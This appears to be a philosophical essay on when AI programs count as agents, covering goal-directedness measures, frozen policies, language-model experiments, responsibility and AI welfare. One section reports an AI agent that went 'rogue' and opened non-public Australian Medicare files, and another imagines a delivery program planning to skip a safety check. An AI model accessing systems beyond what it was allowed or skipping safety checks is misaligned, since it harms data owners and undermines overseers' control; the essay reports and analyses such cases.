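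The thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their direction from whatever made them. The designers are the part of this combined system that adapts, which again raises the question of whether they deserve the credit.

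*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds a graded notion of "functional agency" on this definition. To have it, a system must act towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The thermostat meets only the first condition. The defender meets the first and third, but it is doubtful whether its weights represent outcomes. They might count as a simple association, the lowest grade the paper allows.

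### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming a certain goal than by guessing at random. A system can pursue a goal well or badly, so they use a family of predictions for different levels of competence. In a single choice, the predicted probability of action a is proportional to

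exp(β × U(a)),

where U(a) is how well a serves the goal on average, and β is the level of competence. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The score uses the value of β that gives the best predictions. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the action actually taken, minus the logarithm of 1/n, where n is the number of possible actions.

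Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that action a probability of 0.8. The logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's actual choice averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

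The next table applies this measure and Kenton and colleagues' test to defenders discussed earlier. The half-trained learner's score of 0.37 per round is the same saving as in the record of 1,000 moves, expressed in natural logarithms instead of bits.

| Defender | Would its policy adapt if its controls were swapped? (Kenton and colleagues) | Score for the goal of blocking (MacDermott and colleagues) |
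|---|---|---|
| Answers built in | No | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | No | 0 |
| Switches after a miss, once it has found the right moves | Yes | 0.69 |
| Learner in its first round | Yes | 0 |
| Learner after eight rewards for each arrow | Yes | 0.37 |

The two tests measure different things. MacDermott and colleagues measure how reliably the system serves a goal now, so the defender with built-in answers scores higher than the half-trained learner. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the goal helps to explain the policy. Only the second test supports the idea that learning is relevant to agency, and the switching program, which Räz said lacks control, also passes it.

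MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, where a program has to reach a goal while wind may blow it off a cliff. As they made the program choose more of its moves at random, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to nearly 0. In a second experiment, as they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best programs scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They explain the overall fall by arguing that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, but the small rise at the end doesn't fit this explanation.

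MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial goal by measuring goals about the effects of a system's actions, not the actions themselves. A system scores 0 for any goal about something it can't influence. This helps only if the modeller chooses sensible variables. Suppose a modeller treats the size of the rock in the pipe as a choice between "fits" and "too small", and considers goals about the flow of water. A rock that fits then scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. They admit that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that it might not hold up when circumstances change. They suggest that changing a system's surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones.

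They criticize Kenton and colleagues' earlier test for depending on an undefined distinction. The modeller has to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events, such as where the mouse ends up. The test finds an agent in the mouse example only with these labels, although the causes and effects are essentially the same without them.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is about attributing goals and beliefs to processes that involve chance, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues the project. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' measure and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

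### Four choices of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any test for agency depends on a frame of reference. They divide the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set in 2009 into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They claim that we have to make a further choice before we can decide whether a system meets any of the four, and that these choices together make up the frame of reference.

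**Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that we can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. We have even more freedom in drawing the boundary of a program. If we include the defender's four weights, the defender changes as it learns. If we count the weights as notes outside it, the defender is a fixed rule that looks up numbers, picks a move and writes new numbers.

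**Source of action.** A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its own fall, but a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their procedure for identifying agents gives different results for different choices of variables. One example is a learning system made of an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which estimates the reward each action will bring. In a detailed model the system contains two agents with different goals, but in a coarser model it is a single agent. If a model of a mouse seeking cheese leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

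Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees seems to have the goal of doing so. To dismiss such a goal as meaningless, we need a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help us predict the system's behavior.

**Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same output for the same input could be called adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or fixed, because its rule never changes. The same choice arose when Räz compared the defender with the switching program.

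Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their four points differ in strength. A bacterium's boundary is less open to choice than a program's, because the bacterium makes its own membrane. In the last example, whether the output depends on the input and whether the rule changes over time are separate questions. Each has a definite answer for any given boundary, so the example does not show that one question has two answers.

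### Whether relative means arbitrary

A choice of frame isn't arbitrary merely because it is a choice, although Abel and colleagues call it arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour in a train moving at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and very nearly 105 relative to the track. Neither figure is the passenger's true speed, but 60 relative to the track would be wrong. Similarly, once we decide what counts as the defender and its moves, and which changes to try, an experiment can show whether those moves adapt. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats its definition of an agent this way. The choices specify what we are measuring, and comparisons between systems are valid only if the choices match.

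Some frames are better than others for a given purpose. A model of the mouse that leaves out the cheese will give bad forecasts once somebody moves the cheese. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a basis for choosing frames. If so, the choice is not arbitrary for someone who wants to predict or explain.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, uses this idea to explain why scientific fields disagree. A slime mould, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, can find the shortest path through a maze to food, and finds the next best one if researchers cut the first. According to Hallgren, a control theorist would see simple feedback, a developmental biologist would see goals, and a cognitive scientist might deny that this is agency. He regards the three descriptions as ways of compressing the same behaviour. They lead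 to different predictions, for example about how the mould copes with unfamiliar disturbances, and he says that which predictions succeed depends on the situation. So the fields can test their descriptions against each other, although none may be best for every purpose.

A remaining worry is that agency seems to require an observer. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) says that in its model the observer imposes the goal, and that a different observer might attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system. If nothing could be an agent until somebody described it as one, there could be no first describer, which is the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues raised about boundaries. Dennett's appeal to patterns suggests an answer. Agency depends on whether a description in terms of goals would help someone predict the system, and this can be true before anyone has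 given the description, just as a frame of reference in physics doesn't need anybody in it.

Experiments can also distinguish between many of the goals a system might have. Rewarding the defender for misses would help show whether it is trying to block the attacker or to collect rewards. Dennett accepts that two sets of beliefs and desires might still predict a system equally well after every such experiment, and he thinks there would then be no further fact about which set the system really had. Searle would disagree, at least about people, because he thinks a conscious thought has a definite content regardless of what anyone could predict from it.

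## Whether a program that has stopped learning is still an agent

People who think agency depends on learning disagree about whether the learning has to continue. Engineers often train a program and then fix its settings before using it, so the answer affects many programs besides the defender.

After eight rewards for each arrow, the defender goes the right way nine times in ten. If we then turn off its learning rule, it becomes a frozen program, one whose learned settings no longer change while people use it. It will block nine attacks in ten for as long as the attacker keeps to his pattern, but if the arrows switch meanings, it will block one in ten and never recover. A programmer who has never seen this defender could type the weights 9, 1, 1 and 9 into a second copy of the program and leave the learning rule off. The two programs would then be identical except for how they got their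 weights.

One can call the frozen learner an agent because of its history, say that neither program is an agent because neither is learning, or hold that either both are agents or neither is, because they behave alike. The table applies these views to four versions of the defender. Its last column assumes that the trained defender behaves well enough to count as an agent.

| Defender | If history counts | If present learning counts | If behaviour counts |
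|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, still learning | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Trained, then frozen | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Weights typed in, learning off | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Weights typed in, learning on | Not an agent at first | Agent | Agent |

### If history counts

Dretske's conditions concern how a habit formed, so a habit formed in the right way can still produce actions after the learning stops. Past training seems to be enough for Butlin too, though a frozen copy of the maze program would be a better example for him, since the defender never met his definition.

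On this view, you could not tell which of the two machines is the agent by inspecting them. The view is coherent, since other categories also depend on history. Two red patches of skin may be exactly alike although only one is sunburn, because a lamp caused the other. But a doctor would treat both patches the same way, and predicting what the two machines will do wouldn't require knowing their histories either.

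A program's history matters more when we are giving credit. The programmer who typed in the weights chose the odds of every move, so he has a claim to credit for the blocks, whereas nobody chose the odds for the trained defender. But a disk fault could also write 9, 1, 1 and 9 over the weights of an untrained program. The program would then have odds that nobody chose, but it would have learned nothing. If learning matters only because it weakens the programmer's claim, this accidental defender should count as much as the trained one, and anyone who denies that it counts has to explain what else learning adds.

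Copying raises another problem, because if an engineer loads the trained weights onto 100 computers, none of those 100 programs has ever received a reward. They seem to inherit the original's history, since their weights result from its rewards. But then a programmer who reads the four weights off the trained defender's screen and types them into a new program also passes on that history. Whether the new program is an agent would depend on whether he copied the weights or thought of them himself.

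In 1987 Davidson described a human parallel, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. He can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and his words mean nothing, because he never learned them. On the standard theory of action, he therefore performs no action when he unlocks Davidson's front door. Dretske's learning requirement implies the same.

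This is hard to believe, because Swampman would try another key if the lock stuck, and he would stop if he noticed that he was at the wrong house. One can reasonably reply that our concepts were not made for coincidences that never happen, like Swampman, but that reply doesn't apply to programs, because people type settings into them every day.

Swampman resembles the typed-in defender with its learning rule on, because he will remember tomorrow what happened today. Supporters of the history view can say that he gradually becomes an agent, as Räz says of newborns. From his first minute, Swampman compares what he expects with what happens and corrects himself, so it is hard to see how a past would strengthen the case that he is acting. By comparison, the frozen defender has little apart from its history, only four numbers and a random draw.

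### If present learning counts

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, argued in a comment on the Alignment Forum that agency involves learning about an environment and using that knowledge to pursue a goal. She therefore counts Q-learning as an agent, but not the policy it produces. Likewise, she considers AlphaGo together with its training process an agent of a sort, because the combination could in principle learn other games, but she does not consider the trained player alone an agent.

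The field's usage doesn't settle whether "agent" refers to the training process or to the trained policy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that researchers concentrate on modelling environments and treat the agent as little more than a way to deliver a solution. Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, objects to using the word for trained policies. He points out that researchers already did this in 1995, so the habit can't rest on evidence about what modern training produces. He compares it to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before investigating.

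A reviewer, writing below Turner's essay, argues that he takes a valid point too far. The reviewer defines an agent as a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. By this definition, the reviewer finds a much stronger case for calling the training procedure an agent than for calling the policy one. On this account the policy is the plan, and carrying it out is the last stage of what the whole system does.

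This helps explain who acts when training ends on Monday and the frozen defender blocks a door on Tuesday. The reviewer can answer that the whole system does, just as a woman who plans her route on Monday and follows it without further thought on Tuesday still walks it herself. But Tuesday's block then counts as an action only because of what happened on Monday, so the system's history matters after all.

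Requiring that the program still be learning raises a different difficulty. The defender's weights change only after a move, so the steps from the arrow to the move are the same whether the learning rule is on or off. On this requirement, if a technician turned the rule off for one round, the move in that round would not be an action, even though the program made it exactly as it made the moves before and after. One could instead require the capacity to learn from the result, but that capacity affects only later moves, and it is strange for it to determine who made this one.

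Cases of severe amnesia raise the same doubt. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he held conversations and did crosswords. He is an imperfect counterexample because he could still learn some physical skills and keep things in mind briefly. But we would not need to know whether he learned from a crossword to say that he was doing it.

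### If behaviour counts

If only behaviour matters, the frozen learner and a typed-in program that behaves identically are either both agents or both not, and learning is only evidence of agency. Kosoy's comment suggests why it is good evidence. A system that doesn't learn can pursue a goal effectively only if it already contains knowledge of its environment, and in a complex environment that knowledge probably came from earlier learning. For example, nobody could write out the weights of a strong Go program by hand, as anyone could with the answers to the invasion game.

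This view gives up the contrast Räz began with, since the defender with built-in answers blocks more attacks than the learner does. It also has to specify which behaviour counts. After the defender is frozen, the goal of blocking predicts its next move as well as before, but the defender can no longer adapt when someone swaps its controls. It therefore fails the causal test of Kenton and colleagues unless we include the process that trained it. The review of Turner's essay offers a second demanding definition, which requires an agent to pursue its goal effectively in a large variety of environments. A policy trained in one environment can be useless in another, so this definition excludes both the frozen defender and its twin because of what they can't do now.

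Turner thinks it is appropriate to call a computation "agentic" if it plans towards a goal that it represents internally. Neither the frozen defender nor its twin does this. R-Max would still search ahead if someone froze its tables, so it could qualify without any further learning.

### Language models with fixed weights

A language model has billions of weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. At each step the program takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. The same weights can therefore produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

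A language model could play the invasion game with a record of every arrow, move and result in its context. Its weights would be as fixed as the frozen defender's, but after a few misses it might start to go the other way. If it did, it would meet the definition of a learning program. Its context would hold what it had learned, as the four weights do for the ordinary defender. When the conversation ends, the model loses what it learned unless something saves it.

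*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers programs that solve new tasks without any change to their weights, by using a record of what they have observed and done. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. One way to build such a program is to record other programs while they learn and train a network to predict their next moves. A sceptic could say that the network may only imitate the way a learner improves. The evidence that it learns would be stronger if it also succeeded when the reward was somewhere that none of the recorded learners had found it.

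The reviewer of Turner's essay thinks whether a policy is an agent depends on whether it can learn in this way, and calls that "far from obvious". The survey shows that some programs can learn this way, but not that every language model does.

Many language models now go through reinforcement learning before release. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust the weights based on people's ratings of their answers, or on whether a mathematical solution is right or a piece of code works. For Butlin, any case for calling a model an agent rests on this training, not on how well it adapts in conversation. Someone who thinks an agent must still be learning would rest the case on the adaptation instead, because it happens now and the training is over.

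### The case against language models in 2024

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil required both a history and present learning for agency, and argued that language models were "not agents yet". In their model, what an agent does depends on the history available to it, its surroundings, and the ways it can interact with them. Its actions change all three in turn, and it can form new goals as it acts. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to open other things.

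Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately required neither life nor consciousness for agency. They even excluded single-celled organisms, whose reactions to things such as light seem to depend on the kind of organism rather than on what each one has learned. Barandiaran and Almendros, by contrast, argued in the same year that language models are not agents because they don't maintain themselves.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found the missing pieces in two systems from 2023. One was a simulated village whose inhabitants ran on ChatGPT. Each character started with a paragraph about its personality, job and relationships. It then stored what happened to it, drew conclusions from its memories and made daily plans. The village's creators prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and the characters who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and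 Muñoz-Gil thought that, within the simulation, these characters fitted their model, although the creators denied that the characters had genuine agency. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up details.

The other system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to search the web, read manuals, write code and run chemical reactions in a real laboratory. It had only these four tools, and it forgot everything except its basic instructions after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining the characters' memory with Coscientist's access to the world, and letting the combined system learn or write new tools. They thought such systems might exist by the time their paper appeared.

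They counted each character in the village as an agent, even though a person wrote its opening paragraph, because the character went on to add to it. They would presumably also accept that a program with typed-in weights could become an agent by adding to its history, which a frozen defender cannot do.

Much of what they asked for is now common. Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, coding assistants write and save tools for later use, and models can take far more text into account. It is less clear whether these systems form new goals as the monkey does. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, were still unconvinced that external memory and tools solve the problem. They argue that systems built on language models are not "normal agents", because they inherit the models' tendency to make things up and behave unpredictably. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil had also treated made-up answers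 as a sign that agency was missing. This is weak evidence, because people with damaged memories also invent things and can still act.

### Experiments on goal-directedness

Recent experiments measure what these programs do with a goal that somebody gives them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate using one's abilities from having them. They scored each model by

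(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model uses its full ability, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but with a typical error of 10 per cent each time. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model, when tested on measuring alone, measured well enough to reach 17 centimetres, but its towers averaged 16.5, it would score 0.75.

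In other tasks, the models had to name the best way to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers. While the models were building, Everitt and colleagues replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted with irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

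Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its measuring ability allowed.

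These results bear mainly on the view that behaviour counts towards agency, because a program with the same weights but no training history would get the same scores. They show that a fairly stable tendency to pursue a given goal can differ from skill. But a high score is not enough for agency. If we treat blocking as the frozen defender's only ability, its score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), a perfect 1. The measure is informative only for tasks that combine several abilities.

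The experiment was also limited to block-stacking tasks, and its scores concern only the goal in the prompt. A model might have stopped measuring because it was trained to keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses. Newer models may do better.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It had to cross a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, and could see the whole grid as text. The best available move was chosen 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

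When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without a door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model's history affects its behaviour in ways its current task doesn't explain. This doesn't show that agency requires such a history, because an exact copy of the weights would behave the same way however it was produced.

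Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, as Turner recommends, by training a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from it. The network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was poor at finding walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best moves on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal sensibly but with an inaccurate picture of the grid. With only four possible directions, however, some of this agreement could be chance, and overall the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did.

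There is also no proof that the model uses the map. When the researchers altered its internal activity one layer at a time, its choices did not change. They changed only when all the layers were altered together, at certain points in the text. The model could have the map without using it to choose, just as one of the delivery robots displayed scores but didn't steer by them.

Neither experiment shows much about whether the models were learning. To build towers when some actions go wrong, a model must respond to results, but it can correct one mistake without changing how it acts afterwards. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible grids partly because language models, including the most advanced ones, often retraced their steps needlessly when part of the grid was hidden. A more direct test would be to swap the effects of "left" and "right" halfway through a run, without telling the model,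 and check whether it adjusts while its weights stay fixed.

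## What treating a program as an agent would commit us to

Suppose a language model adjusted its moves after somebody secretly swapped its controls, and this convinced us that it was an agent. We would still have to decide how to treat it. Predicting its behavior from its goals commits us to very little. Attributing outcomes to it, blaming it, or protecting it for its own sake commits us to more. These steps depend on different facts about the program, so people can usually accept one without accepting the next.

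### Naming the source of a harm

When a program causes harm that nobody intended, people need to say where the harm came from. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that we can do this without deciding whether the program deserves blame. Formosa and colleagues borrowed their criteria from this paper's three guidelines for agency, which are more exact. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. None of these requires feelings, free will or mental states.

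The defender is interactive, but it may not be autonomous in this strict sense because it changes only when an arrow or a reward arrives. A version whose weights decayed over time, even without input, would be autonomous in this sense.

Whether the defender is adaptable depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer considers. Someone who watches one round sees an arrow and a move, but no sign of adaptation. Over a hundred rounds, the same observer would see the defender's response to a left arrow change, as if it were following a new rule. To a programmer who can read the code and weights, the rule never changes, so the defender is neither adaptable nor an agent.

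If agency is only ignorance of the mechanism, we get the same awkward result, because reading the code would stop the defender from being an agent. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises how Floridi and Sanders use all three guidelines. Floridi and Sanders could reply that we don't judge people at the level of neurons either, so we should consider questions about harm at the level where we watch behaviour over time.

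Floridi and Sanders call a system a moral agent if it can do good or evil. They treat morality as a threshold, so an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. A heating program that must keep a hospital ward between 18 and 24 degrees would count as evil if it once let the ward cool to 17. This sounds absurd because "evil" normally implies blame, which Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave out. Their moral agents include animals and organisations, and need not have obligations. For example, a dog that finds a lost climber has done something good, although nobody thinks it had a duty to look for him.

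### An apology in Sydney

A recent case shows how people distinguish who did something from who must answer for it. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the files held statistics, and OpenAI said the agent had not reached any personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

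News reports attributed the breach to the agent itself. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says it had gone "rogue", and Dar's (2026) *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister also spoke of a rogue AI agent. But nobody expected the agent to explain itself. The committee questioned Kwon, who promised that the company would report future incidents immediately, even if it didn't yet understand them. He also said it was now monitoring models in real time during tests and reviewing tests back to November 2025.

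According to KBC, Kwon admitted that both the breach and the company's handling of it afterwards were failures. The agent had no part in the handling. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. So even someone who blamed the agent entirely for the breach would have to blame people for the delay.

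The reporters' choice of words is weak evidence that the agent really acted, since people also say that a storm tore off a roof. Kwon himself once described AI agents differently, saying they can "be used in an accidental way", which makes them sound like tools. But by naming the agent, the reporters told readers that no employee had set out to open the files. That was useful to know because disciplining an employee would not prevent another breach, whereas changing how the company trained and monitored its models might.

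"Responsible" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causing something, being legally liable for it and having a role that includes dealing with it. OpenAI accepted that it had such a role when it apologised and promised changes. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, so OpenAI's legal liability was undecided.

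### Whether agency shields the makers

If we say that a program did some harm, its makers might claim that they didn't do it. OpenAI didn't make this claim in Sydney, but calling a program "rogue" suggests it, and another company might try it in court. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. It considers imaginary programs controlled by tables, and concludes that a program that can't modify its table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

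The defender with built-in answers and the frozen defender are both programs of this kind. The learning defender is harder to classify because it changes its weights but not the rule for changing them. Learning weakens the designers' claim to credit for a particular block, and it may seem that their blame for a particular harm should weaken by the same amount.

But people can be to blame for harm they didn't intend, even though they deserve no credit for unintended benefits. Suppose a man leaves a candle burning beside a curtain and goes out. If the fire happens to destroy only a wasps' nest, he deserves no credit, because he didn't intend it. He is still to blame if it burns down his neighbour's house, because he took a risk with something that wasn't his. Designers who release a program without knowing what it will learn have also taken a risk, and the less they can foresee, the more care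 they owe to the people it might harm.

Blaming one party does not make another less to blame. If a father gives his car keys to a ten-year-old and she drives into a wall, he is to blame even though she was driving. Two adults who plan a robbery together can each be fully to blame for it. So even if a program deserved blame, its makers would be no less to blame.

In practice, voters and juries may still hear "the agent did it" as an excuse. Anyone who uses those words can avoid this by also saying who trained the agent and who let it run.

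### Whether a program built on reward could be to blame

Blaming a program is harder to justify than naming it as a source. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame. Véliz also thinks responsibility requires feeling, but Semler disagrees.

Sripada gives an argument against blaming such programs that doesn't depend on whether they are conscious (*Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, talk at UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, 2026). It concerns the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each outcome brings. A designer or biology has to supply this rule in advance, and it determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.

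An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes might end up with grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which action leads to which food. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose actions that lead to cheese. In Sripada's terms, it can't "knowingly and competently" choose grapes.

A program rewarded for eating cheese but not grapes can't learn to prefer grapes. Suppose it could rewrite its reward function and first worked out what would follow. If cheese is worth 10 points, grapes are worth nothing and it eats ten times a day, it can expect 100 points a day by leaving the function alone, but 0 if it rewrites the function and eats only grapes, because it has to judge the change by its current function. It judges every change this way, so learning never gives it a reason to adopt a different reward function.

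If the agent pursued something cruel instead of cheese, it couldn't knowingly and competently do good, and it couldn't learn to stop being cruel. Sripada concludes that, intuitively, it wouldn't be morally responsible for the bad things it did.

He accepts that such an agent can come to care about new things. Someone might grow to love the Detroit Lions, an American football team, after watching their games with his father and friends, but only because he already liked company and displays of athletic skill. The attachments he can form still depend on something he didn't choose.

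Sripada considers several ways of escaping the conclusion:

- Making some of the agent's choices random would make it less predictable, but would not help it to choose good actions knowingly.
- A higher-level reward function could let the agent choose among lower-level ones, but somebody would have had to fix the higher-level function in advance.
- Designers could tell the agent to do whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. It might then reason its way to the principle that it should not deceive people for its own gain. But an agent told to do whatever serves its selfish interests could follow the same reasoning and have no motive to act on the result.

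One way to avoid this conclusion is to compare learning values with learning facts. Two people who start with different opinions about whether a coin is fair will come to agree after enough tosses, unless one of them began with complete certainty. Agents with different reward functions might also come to agree. Sripada replies that the two people's opinions correspond to an agent's estimates of what its actions will bring, which do improve with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy the two people use to revise their opinions, which no number of tosses changes.

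Unlike van Inwagen's consequence argument, this argument doesn't assume that the past determines everything that happens. It also doesn't rely on the philosopher Galen Strawson's premise that people are responsible for an action only if they are also responsible for the desires behind it.

The weakest step in Sripada's argument is the last, which relies on intuition. A cruel man who understands what he is doing and prefers to do it is a standard example of someone who deserves blame, and few of us would first ask whether he could have learned to prefer something else. Praise causes a similar problem. An agent whose reward function favoured kindness could not knowingly and competently be cruel, so by the same reasoning it would deserve no praise. Yet we don't think less of a woman because she could never bring herself to betray a friend. Sripada could answer that we admire her loyalty as we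 admire a beautiful voice, without holding her responsible for it, but many people would find that hard to accept.

The argument may also apply to people. Sripada has elsewhere defended the idea that human beings are reinforcement learners, though he calls it an open empirical question. If we are, his argument implies that nobody is truly responsible for anything. Someone who wants to blame people but not programs would need another difference between them, such as feeling.

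In any case, the argument doesn't count against crediting a program with what it does. It assumes that the agent chooses the cheese, and its conclusion is only that the agent couldn't deserve blame for its choices.

### Protection without feeling

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes two routes by which an AI system might become a moral patient. One is consciousness. The other is what the paper calls robust agency, which a system that feels nothing might have. The paper sets aside thermostats and programs that learn simple games such as tic-tac-toe, which also leaves out the defender. Robust agency requires a system to pursue goals through more demanding mental states and processes, and the paper distinguishes three levels of it.

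An intentional agent pursues its goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, and can accept or reject them. A rational agent can also ask whether its attitudes and actions are justified, and can adopt principles as rules of conduct. For example, a program that managed deliveries and really had such states might, as an intentional agent, want the parcels to arrive early and plan to skip a safety check. If it were also reflective, it might notice its desire to skip checks and want to be rid of it. If it were rational as well, it might conclude that nobody in its position should skip checks, and make that a rule.

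Each level of agency gives a possible reason for moral concern. If a being has desires, perhaps its life goes better when they are satisfied. If it can also reflect, it may care about how others treat it and which of its desires it acts on. Rational beings that can communicate can make agreements, and the tradition of Immanuel Kant holds that we owe them respect, which goes beyond compassion.

Long and colleagues endorse this route cautiously. They claim a "realistic, non-negligible possibility" that robust agency is enough for moral patienthood and that some AI systems will be robust agents by about 2035. As evidence of progress, they cite systems such as Voyager, which uses a language model to play Minecraft. Voyager sets itself goals, writes code to achieve them and saves the code that works for later use. They say that such programs have some key properties of robust agents, but they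 don't claim that the programs are robust agents.

The argument has a moral half and a factual half, and doubts about the two multiply. Long and colleagues illustrate this with consciousness. If there is a 30 to 50 per cent chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and a 30 to 50 per cent chance that a certain system is conscious if so, then the chance that it is conscious is between 9 and 25 per cent. Similarly, someone might give a 10 per cent chance to the idea that robust agency matters without feeling, and a 50 per cent chance to a future system's having it. The chance that the system is a moral patient by this route would then be 5 per cent. (These last figures are only for illustration.)

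Long and colleagues think a non-negligible chance that AI systems matter morally justifies early steps. They ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. They also warn that caring for systems that don't matter morally could harm people and animals that do.

### Whether an unfelt loss can harm anyone

Suppose a program's goal is to sort an archive of photographs, and an engineer switches it off halfway through. If the program feels nothing, it isn't disappointed. The unfinished work may be bad for the owner of the photographs, but it is hard to see how it could be bad for the program. More generally, one can object that frustrating an agent's goal doesn't harm the agent if it feels nothing.

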